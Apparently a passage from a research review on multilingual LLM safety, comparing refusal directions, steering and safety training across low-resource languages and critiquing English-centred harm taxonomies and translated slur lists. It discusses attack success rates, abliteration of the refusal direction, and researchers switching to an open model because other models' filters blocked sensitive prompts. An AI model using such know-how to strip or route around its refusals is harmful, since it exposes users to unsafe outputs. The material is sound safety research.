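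One exception isn't enough to tell whether Yoruba is unusual or typical of low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. Ivanova put each language in a resource class from 0 to 5, where 5 has the most resources.

| Language | Resource class | Compliance with harmful prompts | After adding the English direction |
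|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | not reported |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | not reported |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 43% |

Compliance here means any reply that the judge model didn't class as a refusal, so it can include confused replies. In Belarusian, the ASR was only about 16%, so roughly a third of the non-refusals weren't unsafe answers. The 92.0% for Tajik may therefore overstate how often Qwen actually helped. Still, adding the English direction roughly halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so Qwen can evidently refuse at least many of the prompts in both languages when the signal is strong enough.

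Ivanova also computed a direction from each of the new languages. The Belarusian direction worked in other languages nearly as well as the English one. The paper concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, but this is a little too strong, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%. A direction computed in a language where the model almost never refuses seems to contain some of the refusal signal, but less of it.

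A test at a single layer can also miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the model. Ivanova took the direction from layer 30, where the signal was clear in English, but the direction lined up best with English at around layers 35 to 40 in Bashkir and around layers 20 to 25 in Tajik.

These results come from one model and from machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages or share words with them, and was least confident in the Bashkir. Some apparent failures in Bashkir may be due to bad translations.

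### Harm that registers too weakly

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on weak signals. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tests Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language. It groups the languages into tiers using the same Common Crawl thresholds as MultiJail.

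On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma's refusal rate dropped the least between high- and low-resource languages, from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8% and Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5%. The judge model was more likely to mislabel an answer as a refusal than the reverse, so the true rates in low-resource languages are probably somewhat lower.

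To test whether the models still detected harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one refusal direction for each model from the ten high-resource languages combined, then scored prompts in the other languages along that direction. In most of these languages, including some where the model refused few harmful prompts, the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85.

However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall. For example, a model might refuse when a prompt scores above 10. In English, harmful prompts might average 14 and harmless ones 4, while in a low-resource language they might average 8 and 2. The two groups would still be easy to tell apart, but most harmful prompts would score too low for the model to refuse. Adding more of the direction restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource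 ones, as expected if their lower scores were the cause.

If the scores have only shifted, a few examples should be enough to find the new dividing line. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. During generation, they used the classifier's output to decide whether to strengthen or weaken the refusal signal. Across the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

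The 32 examples mattered much more for Llama than for the other two models. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, so a higher number means the model is better at refusing only what it should.

| Model | Unchanged | Classifier with high-resource data only | With 32 target-language examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
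| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement without any examples in the target language, but Llama got worse without them and much better with them. A dividing line learned from high-resource languages may therefore not work in other languages, even when the direction does.

The result suggests that, in these models, much of the information needed to refuse is already present. The 64 safety dialogues set the threshold of a classifier that acts on the model's activations as it generates text. They weren't used to fine-tune the model, so the result doesn't show that 64 training records would have the same effect, or how many would.

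It is less certain how much of that information is about harm. The harmful prompts come from safety test sets, while the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. A direction that separates them could partly reflect subject matter, because requests about weapons use different words from requests about recipes. The classifier also did worse on less explicit harms, such as leaks of private information, in a separate Indonesian benchmark. A stricter test would use pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, like those that Neuwinger and colleagues generate.

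Yoruba is again an exception. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, nearly twice its rate in Swahili, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. A builder would do better to check whether Qwen understands the requests before adding refusals in Yoruba.

### Four African languages and a much weaker signal

A second study of low-resource languages seems to support the opposite conclusion. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili retained very little of the English refusal signal. They built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model is supposed to decline. Native speakers corrected Google translations to produce a literal version of each prompt, then produced a localised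 version by rewriting it in phrasing their communities would be more likely to use.

To measure transfer, Oppong and colleagues computed the English refusal direction, *r_EN*, and the equivalent difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the target language, *r_L*. The share of the English direction that the target language retains is

retention = ( *r_EN* · *r_L* ) / ( *r_EN* · *r_EN* ) × 100%

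A value of 100% means moving from harmless to harmful prompts shifts the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way.

At layer 16, retention was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. Retention was negative for Swahili in Mistral and Qwen, and for Amharic in Llama.

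Localising the prompts made little difference in most cases. The literal and localised displacements pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996 (1 means exactly the same direction). This similarity comes partly from the method, because both displacements subtract the same harmless average. Some prompts were also only lightly rewritten. In one published Swahili pair, the only change is a more colloquial word for "fake". The result doesn't show that models handle local harms as well as translated ones, since a reworded English question may contain no local harm.

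Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to refuse, and the averages were only 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. This measure adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so it misses refusals worded any other way. It averages about 0.2% for Swahili, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili prompts and Llama 38.6%. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is too large to treat the phrase-based figure as a refusal rate.

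The paper argues that the models understand harmful requests but fail to connect them to refusal. Its main example is a Swahili reply from Mistral, which it describes as coherent and showing a clear understanding of the request. But according to the native speaker's note on the same example, Mistral failed to understand the literal prompt and had limited understanding of the localised one. This suggests a comprehension failure, at least in this case.

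### Whether the two studies conflict

Harmful and harmless prompts can be separable in the target language even when retention is low. Suppose the English direction is (4, 0) and the displacement in the target language is (0.4, 3). Retention is (4 × 0.4) / (4 × 4), or 10%, but the two groups are still about 3 units apart, almost entirely along the second dimension. A classifier that uses both dimensions may separate them easily.

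Aziz and colleagues, though, found separation along the high-resource direction itself. In this example, the groups are only 0.4 apart along that direction, and how well this separates them depends on how much the scores vary within each group. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this falls to 61%. The same data can therefore give a low retention and a high AUC, because retention is measured relative to the gap in English, while AUC depends on the size of the gap relative to the variation among prompts.

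Negative retention is harder to reconcile with good separation. It means harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, so the English direction would usually rank them in the wrong order. The two studies can be compared because both tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and language | Harmful prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) | Harmless prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) | Retention, literal prompts (Oppong and colleagues) | Retention, localised prompts (Oppong and colleagues) |
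|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | 7.0% | −7.4% | −7.6% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | −1.1% | −2.3% |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −1.2% | 0.5% |

The studies' results are consistent for Llama but not for Qwen. Llama refuses more harmful prompts in Swahili than in Amharic, and it also retains more of the English direction in Swahili. Qwen refuses five times as many harmful prompts in Swahili as in Amharic, but it retains almost none of the English direction in either language.

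The choice of layer might explain some of the disagreement about Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. It can't explain much of the disagreement about Qwen, where the layers were 15 and 16. The two studies also used different directions. Pooling ten languages should average out some features peculiar to English, and in Qwen the pooled direction affected refusal more strongly than the English one did.

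The prompts are the most likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language, so subtracting the harmless average removes much of what is specific to the language. In LoDNA, the harmless prompts come from a different dataset for almost every language. English uses a prompt-safety dataset, Swahili and Hausa use Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset, and Twi uses parallel English and Twi text. The displacement for Twi therefore reflects differences in the type of text as well as in harm.

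This alone can make retention negative. In the example above, suppose the harmful prompts stay the same, but the harmless prompts in the target language come from a different kind of text that lies 0.7 further along the English direction. The displacement changes from (0.4, 3) to (−0.3, 3), and retention falls from 10% to −7.5%, which is close to the figure for Amharic in Llama.

PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from sets of openly malicious instructions, while LoDNA's examples of harmful prompts include a question about whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation. A model has little reason to refuse that question in any language, so including such questions makes the English direction a less precise measure of refusal.

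Aziz and colleagues provide stronger evidence on whether models detect harm at all, because their harmful and harmless prompts are parallel across languages. LoDNA has better translations, since native speakers corrected them, but its retention figures could reflect either a missing refusal signal or a mismatch between datasets. Translating one set of harmless prompts into all four languages and rerunning the analysis at several layers would largely settle the question.

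Qwen may also fail to refuse in Amharic because it can't write a refusal, even when it detects the harm. With the 32 examples, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts. But for 52.1% of all harmful prompts, the classifier flagged the prompt and Qwen still didn't refuse, even with the refusal signal strengthened. Native speakers who reviewed outputs for Oppong and colleagues found badly corrupted script in Qwen's Amharic, and the judge model that Aziz and colleagues used counts a garbled reply as a non-refusal. If this is the cause, Qwen needs training on writing Amharic, including well-written refusals, more than it needs harder harmful prompts.

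### An order for diagnosis

The cheapest checks come first, and they can save a builder from paying for the wrong data.

1. Have a speaker of the language check the failed prompts, then ask the model to restate each one in English. If the translation is wrong, correct it. If the model can't restate a sound prompt, collect ordinary text and instructions in that language before adding many refusals.
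2. Test harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, and label incoherent replies separately from refusals. If the model understands both kinds but treats them alike, it needs more of these contrasting pairs.
3. For an open model, compute the refusal direction from languages in which it refuses reliably, and score the same pairs at several layers. Poor separation is another reason to collect contrasting pairs. If the pairs separate well but the harmful ones score too low, start with a small set of both kinds and measure the effect before paying for more.
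4. If harmful prompts score high and the model still doesn't refuse, have a speaker read the replies. The model may need examples of how to write a refusal in that language.

A closed model allows only the first two checks and a reading of its replies. These can show whether the model understands a request and treats it differently from a harmless one, but not whether it detects the harm too weakly or not at all. Contrasting pairs are therefore the safer choice, because they help with either fault.

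## Listing the harms and slurs that an English taxonomy leaves out

Contrasting pairs can only cover harms that someone has listed. A language model that generates safety data writes about the categories and examples in its instructions and is unlikely to write about anything else. Krasnodębska and colleagues translated one set of examples for every language in RefusEU, so the Latvian and Italian requests came from the same ideas.

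The taxonomy also affected which requests were kept. RefusEU would have dropped a request about a local harm if either of its two judge models missed the harm. The test set then included 100 requests per language from each of the same 14 categories. A model could pass all 1,400 requests in a language and still fail on a harm outside those categories without any effect on its score.

Many other projects use Llama Guard's 14 categories or similar ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 13: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. The fourteenth covers misuse of a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run programs.

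This is a sensible but incomplete list of things that most countries would want a model to refuse. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced the classifier, presented its original taxonomy as a sample because the field had no common standard. It also separated the taxonomy, which names the risk categories, from the guidelines, which define acceptable and unacceptable replies in each category. Two countries may need different guidelines for the same category.

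Local detail can also disappear when researchers merge lists. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, maps the labels of several datasets onto the hazard list behind Llama Guard's 13 categories, and one dataset's label for sexual orientation ends up under sexual content. A request to insult gay people belongs under hate, so anyone who looks for such requests there may miss them. *Lost in Localization* (2025) instead maps the categories of 11 safety classifiers onto a taxonomy written for Singapore, which preserves the local labels.

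### Four kinds of omission

Some harms have no category. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) includes false accounts of traditional practices in its list of harms for Indonesia. An invented history of a village ceremony is neither a crime nor clearly hate, so none of the 14 categories would lead a generator to write a request for one. Azmi and colleagues show that SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, gives unsafe or culturally inappropriate replies about Kejawen, a Javanese spiritual tradition.

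In other cases the category exists, but its examples leave out local groups, organisations, products or slurs. Lemofouet and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The "specialised advice" category arguably covers this. But a generator given only English examples will probably produce requests about products sold in English-speaking countries, and a model trained on those requests may not recognise the Hausa name of a poison.

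The law on speech can also differ between countries. IndoSafety treats support for the separation of any Indonesian territory as a harm and refusal as the correct response. In Britain, writing a leaflet for Scottish independence is ordinary party work. Azmi and colleagues base this rule on convention, so a builder would still need to look up what Indonesian law forbids. Some projects start from legal texts instead. *SGHateCheck* (2024), a set of hate-speech tests for Singapore, refers to the country's Penal Code, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe ML-Bench, a benchmark that draws on regional regulations and covers 14 languages.

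Finally, data with the right category, groups and legal line may still not reflect how people write. The toxic posts in *Safe at the Margins* (2025) are in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and mix dialect words, abbreviations and several languages within a sentence. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hateful and abusive tweets in 15 African languages, includes Moroccan Arabic in both Arabic and Latin script. It reports that language-identification software is often inaccurate on African languages, largely because of mixed languages and multiple scripts. A pipeline that filters by language, as RefusEU's does, could therefore delete the kinds of requests that the dataset lacks.

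Each omission needs a different repair. A missing harm needs a new category, and a category with only foreign examples needs local names. A difference in law needs a new guideline, and a missing dialect or script needs requests written by people who use it.

### Why a translated slur list fails

One way to fill in the hate category is to translate an English list of slurs. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine translation project at Meta, made the largest attempt, with toxicity lists for 200 languages. Translators worked from an English template that included notes on ambiguous entries. The median list has 143 entries, and a few long lists raise the average to 271. The paper acknowledges that starting from English is a problem because toxicity depends on culture.

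An insult can lose its offensive meaning when it is translated literally. *Explain the Flag* (2026) discusses an English insult for women that literally means a female animal. The word-for-word translation is the name of the animal, which may not be an insult in the other language. A generator given that translation may write about pets, and a filter that uses it will flag people who write about pets.

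Automatic translation doesn't always produce real words either. The Czech version of HurtLex, an automatically translated lexicon of hurtful words, has 3,015 entries. A native speaker recognised only 2,231 (74%) as correct Czech, according to *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (2023). The speaker checked only whether each entry was a Czech word, so the share that is hurtful is probably lower.

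An ordinary local word can be abusive in some contexts, and a list that starts from English has no entry that would lead to it. Muhammad and colleagues describe a Hausa word that means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. They noticed the problem when a pilot round of labelling showed that most of the Hausa tweets they had found by searching for abusive keywords were neutral. If a builder lists the word as a slur, the model may refuse northerners who are talking about their friends, but leaving it out may cause the model to miss the insult in the south, so the list needs to record where the word is abusive.

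Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves without hostility. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for English hate-speech detectors, includes harmless sentences of this kind, which members of the groups concerned reviewed for realism. *SGHateCheck* adapted these tests for Singapore and dropped the reclaimed slurs in languages that have no such use. Translating the English sentences directly would have produced insults labelled "harmless" in those languages.

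One word can also have two roles within a single language. For *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (2023), annotators in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya supplied terms from their own countries. They labelled one German word for gay people both as the name of a group and as a slur. A list that only records whether a word is offensive can't represent this. *Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* (2021) does slightly better, with a lexicon of 1,000 offensive Portuguese expressions that marks each one as dependent on context or not.

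Even a well-made word list is a poor filter. According to *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), the lists for 200 languages include some words for body parts, which also appear in questions to a doctor. Word lists also miss hateful text that contains no slur (*Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, 2021). Dataset builders will learn more about a slur by asking speakers of the language to write two requests that contain it, one hateful and one harmless.

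### Who decided what counts as local harm

Azmi and colleagues kept five general risk areas from the taxonomy behind Do-Not-Answer and added a sixth for Indonesia, based on discussions with experts and a review of earlier research. Their table of harms divides the new area into seven types (the text counts eight):

- ethnicities and cultural practices
- historical controversies
- Indonesian people and institutions
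- misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy
- advocacy of regional separatism
- religions and beliefs
- the supernatural

They wrote 321 prompts for these by hand, about 15 to 25 for each finer subdivision. They then generated more with QwQ-32B, an open model, because the safety filters of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked sensitive prompts. After checking every generated prompt, the team had 1,042 Indonesian prompts in a set of 2,514. For the general areas, they translated English prompts and replaced the foreign details. For instance, "Africans" became "Papuans", and the American social security number became the Indonesian identity number.

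*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that 155 experts in six African countries wrote for a Google project, rather than from a fixed list of harms. The experts included health workers, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and human rights advocates. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. Llama Guard has no category for health rumours, although its specialised advice category might cover some of them.

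For each question, GPT-5 received the country, the subject and any sensitive characteristic, such as religion, and wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into the African languages. An automatic check covered the structure of the English rules, such as their number and format, but not whether people in Ghana or Malawi would agree with them. Four volunteers later reviewed 20 translated examples each, in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, for meaning and cultural fit. Because the experts chose the situations but GPT-5 defined what a good answer was, UbuntuGuard is better evidence about which questions matter locally than about which answers people want.

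*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGToxicGuard, a dataset for Singapore that covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Most of it comes from SGHateCheck, whose makers consulted experts on Singaporean society. It uses 15 vulnerable groups that reflect the country's divisions of race, religion, gender and disability. The dataset adds local groups and slurs to the hate category but doesn't add new categories.

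Local datasets can have the same gaps as English ones. SGHateCheck has 28 kinds of test in Singlish but only 21 each in Malay and Tamil, partly because it leaves out spelling variations in those two languages to simplify translation. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which extends the approach to Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, has extra tests with disguised text for Singlish and Mandarin. Anyone building data in Malay or Tamil would have to collect disguised spellings from scratch.

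AfriHate takes its examples from tweets posted between 2012 and 2023. Native speakers supplied hateful, abusive and controversial keywords to search for, and social media influencers asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form. Native speakers then labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. Searching this way can turn up insults that no expert would think to list, but it misses anything that people don't say on Twitter or that the keywords don't match.

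### What models missed

Azmi and colleagues tested ten models. On the main set of formal Indonesian prompts, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 5.2% for Gemma 2 to 36.7% for Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model. Region-specific prompts were one of the three areas with the worst results, and even SahabatAI, which was built for the region, gave unsafe replies to between 25% and 45% of them.

Fine-tuning Sailor2 on 2,014 IndoSafety prompts with safe replies cut its unsafe replies from 57 to 11 on 123 region-specific prompts in formal Indonesian. In Javanese they fell from 60 to 15, although all the training data was in formal Indonesian. But the training set mixed local and general prompts, and unsafe replies fell in the general areas too, so the result doesn't show how much the local categories contributed. Training a second copy on only the general prompts would show this. GPT-4o also wrote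 the training replies and judged the results, which may have favoured the fine-tuned model.

UbuntuGuard separates the effect of the list from the effect of the language more clearly. Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 judge models on whether each conversation broke its rules. Some judges apply built-in categories, and others can apply new rules given in the prompt. The table gives F1 scores for six of the 15 judges. F1 combines the share of violations that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

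| Judge model | Rules it applies | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | built in | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | built in | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | built in | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | read from prompt | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | read from prompt | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
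| DeepSeek 3.1 | read from prompt | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Llama Guard scored only 50.2 when everything was in English, so language can't explain its low score. The likely reason is that its categories don't match the rules. A synthetic data pipeline that uses Llama Guard as a filter could therefore discard many requests of this kind. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges with built-in categories, since GPT-5's rules define the correct answer and a judge that applies other rules can be marked wrong for a defensible decision. Language still has a large effect on the judges that accept the rules as input. Llama 3.3 lost 22 points when both the conversation and the rules were in an African language.

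Abdullahi and colleagues also found that errors in English were most common in politics and government (6.5%) and in culture and religion (6.3%), compared with 5.7% in health and 5.3% in education. They argue that politics and religion depend more on local norms, which is plausible, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak support for it.

In the Singapore tests, the task made a big difference. GPT-4o mini replied hatefully to another speaker's hateful remark less than 0.4% of the time in every language. When asked to compose a social media post from hateful material, it produced a hateful post 1.5% of the time in English, 32.2% in Singlish and 45.0% in Tamil. Qwen2.5-7B's rates were 0.1% in English and 36.3% in Singlish. Singlish is a variety of English, so even plentiful English safety data evidently doesn't cover how English speakers in Singapore write. But Hu and colleagues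 didn't match the 2,563 English statements item by item with the 2,314 Singlish ones, so the gap could come from the dialect, the local groups and slurs, or both. GPT-4o mini also labelled all the replies, including its own.

AfriHate shows that labels from speakers can help a lot, but not in every language. In Hausa, GPT-4o detected hate with an F1 of 40.8 after seeing 20 labelled examples, while a much smaller classifier trained on the full Hausa data reached 80.5. In Yoruba, GPT-4o scored 53.0 and the classifier only 6.9, probably because the data contains just 150 hateful Yoruba tweets. The small number of tweets doesn't fully explain the result, since the classifier scored 68.8 in Zulu, which has 147.

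### Extending the list

A builder can begin with local law. For each existing category, someone who knows that law should record what it forbids, the relevant statute and the date they last checked. Defamation, intellectual property and elections need the most care, since *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) names them as categories that may require up-to-date factual knowledge. A ban on publishing something doesn't by itself mean that a model should refuse to explain or discuss it, so the notes should list the legal rule separately from the reply the builder wants.

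Moderation records, such as removed posts, complaints and appeals from platforms, newspapers and community groups, come next because they contain harms in the words people used. But Muhammad and colleagues report that some regions in the Global South have had no moderation, while elsewhere keyword filters have censored posts regardless of context. Posts removed by mistake are worth collecting as harmless partners in contrasting pairs. Where no records exist, a builder can collect keywords from speakers, as AfriHate did.

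Community reviewers then decide what goes on the list. They should include members of the groups that an entry concerns. For each slur, they should record:

- the group it targets
- where and among whom it is abusive
- any harmless meaning
- whether the group uses it for itself
- common misspellings, abbreviations and scripts

Finding reviewers takes effort. Muhammad and colleagues couldn't recruit annotators for these languages on the usual crowdwork platforms, so they trained native speakers and appointed a lead for each language. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu, where 1 is perfect. When reviewers disagree about a word, the builder can keep it and mark it as context-dependent.

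Each harm should then get a local label, plus a standard label such as a Llama Guard category so that others can compare the data. It should also be marked as global or local, as in the Aya red-teaming data.

### Counting local examples

A dataset can cover every category in every language and still contain almost nothing local. A coverage table shows this. Suppose a team translates 200 English prompts for each of five categories into three languages. Reviewers then count how many prompts in each category and language involve a group, place, law, organisation, product or expression from the community that speaks the language.

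| Category | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Elections | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Specialised advice | 9 of 200 | 23 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Defamation | 6 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Violent crimes | 15 of 200 | 7 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

Only 137 of the team's 3,000 prompts (4.6%) have any local content, and five of the 15 cells have none. Language C has six local prompts out of 1,000. The usual count would still show complete coverage. Adding another 200 translated prompts to each cell would double the dataset without adding any local prompts.

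A zero can mean that reviewers found nothing to list or that nobody looked, so the table should record which. If speakers of language B follow national politics in another language, and reviewers find that election rumours circulate only in that other language, the zero for elections may be acceptable. If nobody has asked speakers of language C about hate, the builder should address that zero first. The builder should also count harmless local prompts in a second table, because training on a cell that contains only harmful prompts could teach the model to refuse any mention of a local group.

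Real data has the same gaps. AfriHate counts hateful tweets by five named targets (disability, ethnicity, gender, politics and religion) in 15 languages, and 16 of the 75 counts are zero. The Tigrinya data has 2,251 tweets that target politics and none that target gender. The keywords used to collect the tweets and the politics of the period are a likelier explanation than an absence of insults against women in Tigrinya on Twitter. Some zeros may also come from missing labels, since the Hausa data contains 343 hateful tweets but its target counts add up to only 72.

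This is also why the hate row needs a further breakdown by group. The 41 local prompts in language A might all concern the same minority. None of these studies establishes how many examples a cell needs, but Azmi and colleagues started each subdivision with 15 to 25 handwritten prompts, which is a reasonable first target.

### Whose view of harm goes on the list

Asking local people or institutions to define harm may mean adopting the view of a government or a majority. IndoSafety's separatism category shows this risk because it protects the state's borders. Under this category, the model refuses to help a user make a peaceful case for independence but can help another user argue against independence. The Pancasila category is easier to defend because it covers only misreadings that justify harms such as discrimination or violence, but someone still has to decide what counts as a misreading.

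Religion raises a similar problem. When judging religious insults, Azmi and colleagues count a reply as harmful if it could offend a religion's followers, even if it contains no insult, so an accurate history of a religious dispute could count as harmful. Moderation records can also be skewed. According to Muhammad and colleagues, moderation has often centred on high-profile people while large hate campaigns against minorities went unnoticed.

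An English taxonomy also reflects somebody's view, so both lists need scrutiny. It would help to record the reason for each entry. If a statute is the only reason, and no reviewer can say who gets hurt, the builder can leave the entry out of the training data. A company that must obey the statute can then apply it as a filter in that country. This matters for languages spoken in several countries. AfriHate lists seven countries where people speak Swahili, and without a country filter, a refusal that satisfies the law in one of them would reach users in the other six.

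Abdullahi and colleagues favour rules that operators supply while the system is running, which would give regions some control over what counts as acceptable. A bad rule is then easier to remove, but also easier for a government to impose.

Lemofouet and colleagues call for communities to take part in defining safety standards. How the reviewers vote matters as much as who they are. AfriHate labeled each tweet by majority vote among a few annotators, and on a panel of three, two people who see nothing wrong can outvote the one member of a minority. Muhammad and colleagues published the individual labels, so others can at least see the disagreement. A builder could also give reviewers from the targeted group a veto over removing an entry. But a group could use the veto to keep fair criticism of itself on the list, so each such entry should be paired with a harmless prompt that the model has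 to answer.

IndoSafety already contains a better approach to disputed politics than refusal. In its category for historical controversies, the model should say that several interpretations exist and that none is authoritative. The model could handle questions about separatism the same way and refuse only when the user asks for help with violence.

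## Choosing which languages to train in, and at what stage

A builder whose list of harms covers 12 languages may not need training data in all 12. If a model that learns to refuse in English also refuses in Latvian, the builder can write all the data in English and spend the money saved on Latvian speakers who test the model. Otherwise, the builder needs training data in Latvian.

English examples that strengthen a model's refusal direction should also help in other languages, because models use much the same direction in most languages that researchers have tested. Two experiments from 2026 support this. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,889 English pairs, which cut its rate of unsafe replies to RefusEU's test requests across 12 European languages from 59.4% to 2.5%. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on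 English safety data alone, and its average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9%.

Some evidence against training only in English comes from models that people already use. Llama 3.1 8B went through Meta's safety training before its release, yet on the RefusEU test it gave unsafe replies to 0.6% of requests in English and 34.6% in Latvian. English-only training also failed to lower Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail, which Miao and colleagues list as 15.2% before training and 23.4% after. Two figures in that row of their table may be swapped, which would make the starting rate 22.8%, but even then the rate did not fall.

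### What RefusEU compared

RefusEU varies the training languages while keeping the method and the 14 crime categories the same. Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to train two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had already abliterated both models, meaning they had removed the refusal direction. Starting with models that rarely refuse makes it easier to see what each training set adds.

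It may also make English training data look more effective than it is. Much of what these models had learned about harm probably survived the procedure, so the English data may only have needed to link that knowledge to refusal again. A model fresh from pretraining has no earlier refusal training to recover.

Llama Guard and PolyGuard labelled the replies to the 16,800 test requests, and GPT-4o mini determined the label when theirs differed. The larger languages in the table are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. All figures after the second column are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

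| Training data | Pairs | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 8B, all | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages | 70B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 59.38 | 67.17 | 68.69 | 67.93 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 2.52 | 1.17 | 9.06 | 5.12 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 3.20 | 0.59 | 5.18 | 2.89 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 2.13 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 2.01 |
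| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 3.52 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

English-only training wasn't enough for the 70B model. Its attack success rate in the six smaller languages was 9.06% after English-only training and 0.77% after balanced training, and balanced training did better in each language. In Slovenian, the English-only version failed 19.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for Meta's released 70B model.

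The 8B results suggest the opposite. The paper states that balanced training gave the lowest ASR for both models, but in its table, balanced training ranks last of the four for the 8B model. It did best in the larger languages and worst in the smaller ones, where the extra data should have helped most. English-only training was also no worse for this model on two outside benchmarks of toxic text. On one, its ASR was 0.99%, compared with 2.23% for balanced training, and on the other the two were practically tied at about 3%.

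Part of the difference between the models may come from how the team made the data. The abliterated 70B model wrote the rejected replies, and its standard version wrote the refusals. DPO therefore moved the 70B model away from its own answers and towards those of its standard version, while the 8B model had to learn from a larger model's replies.

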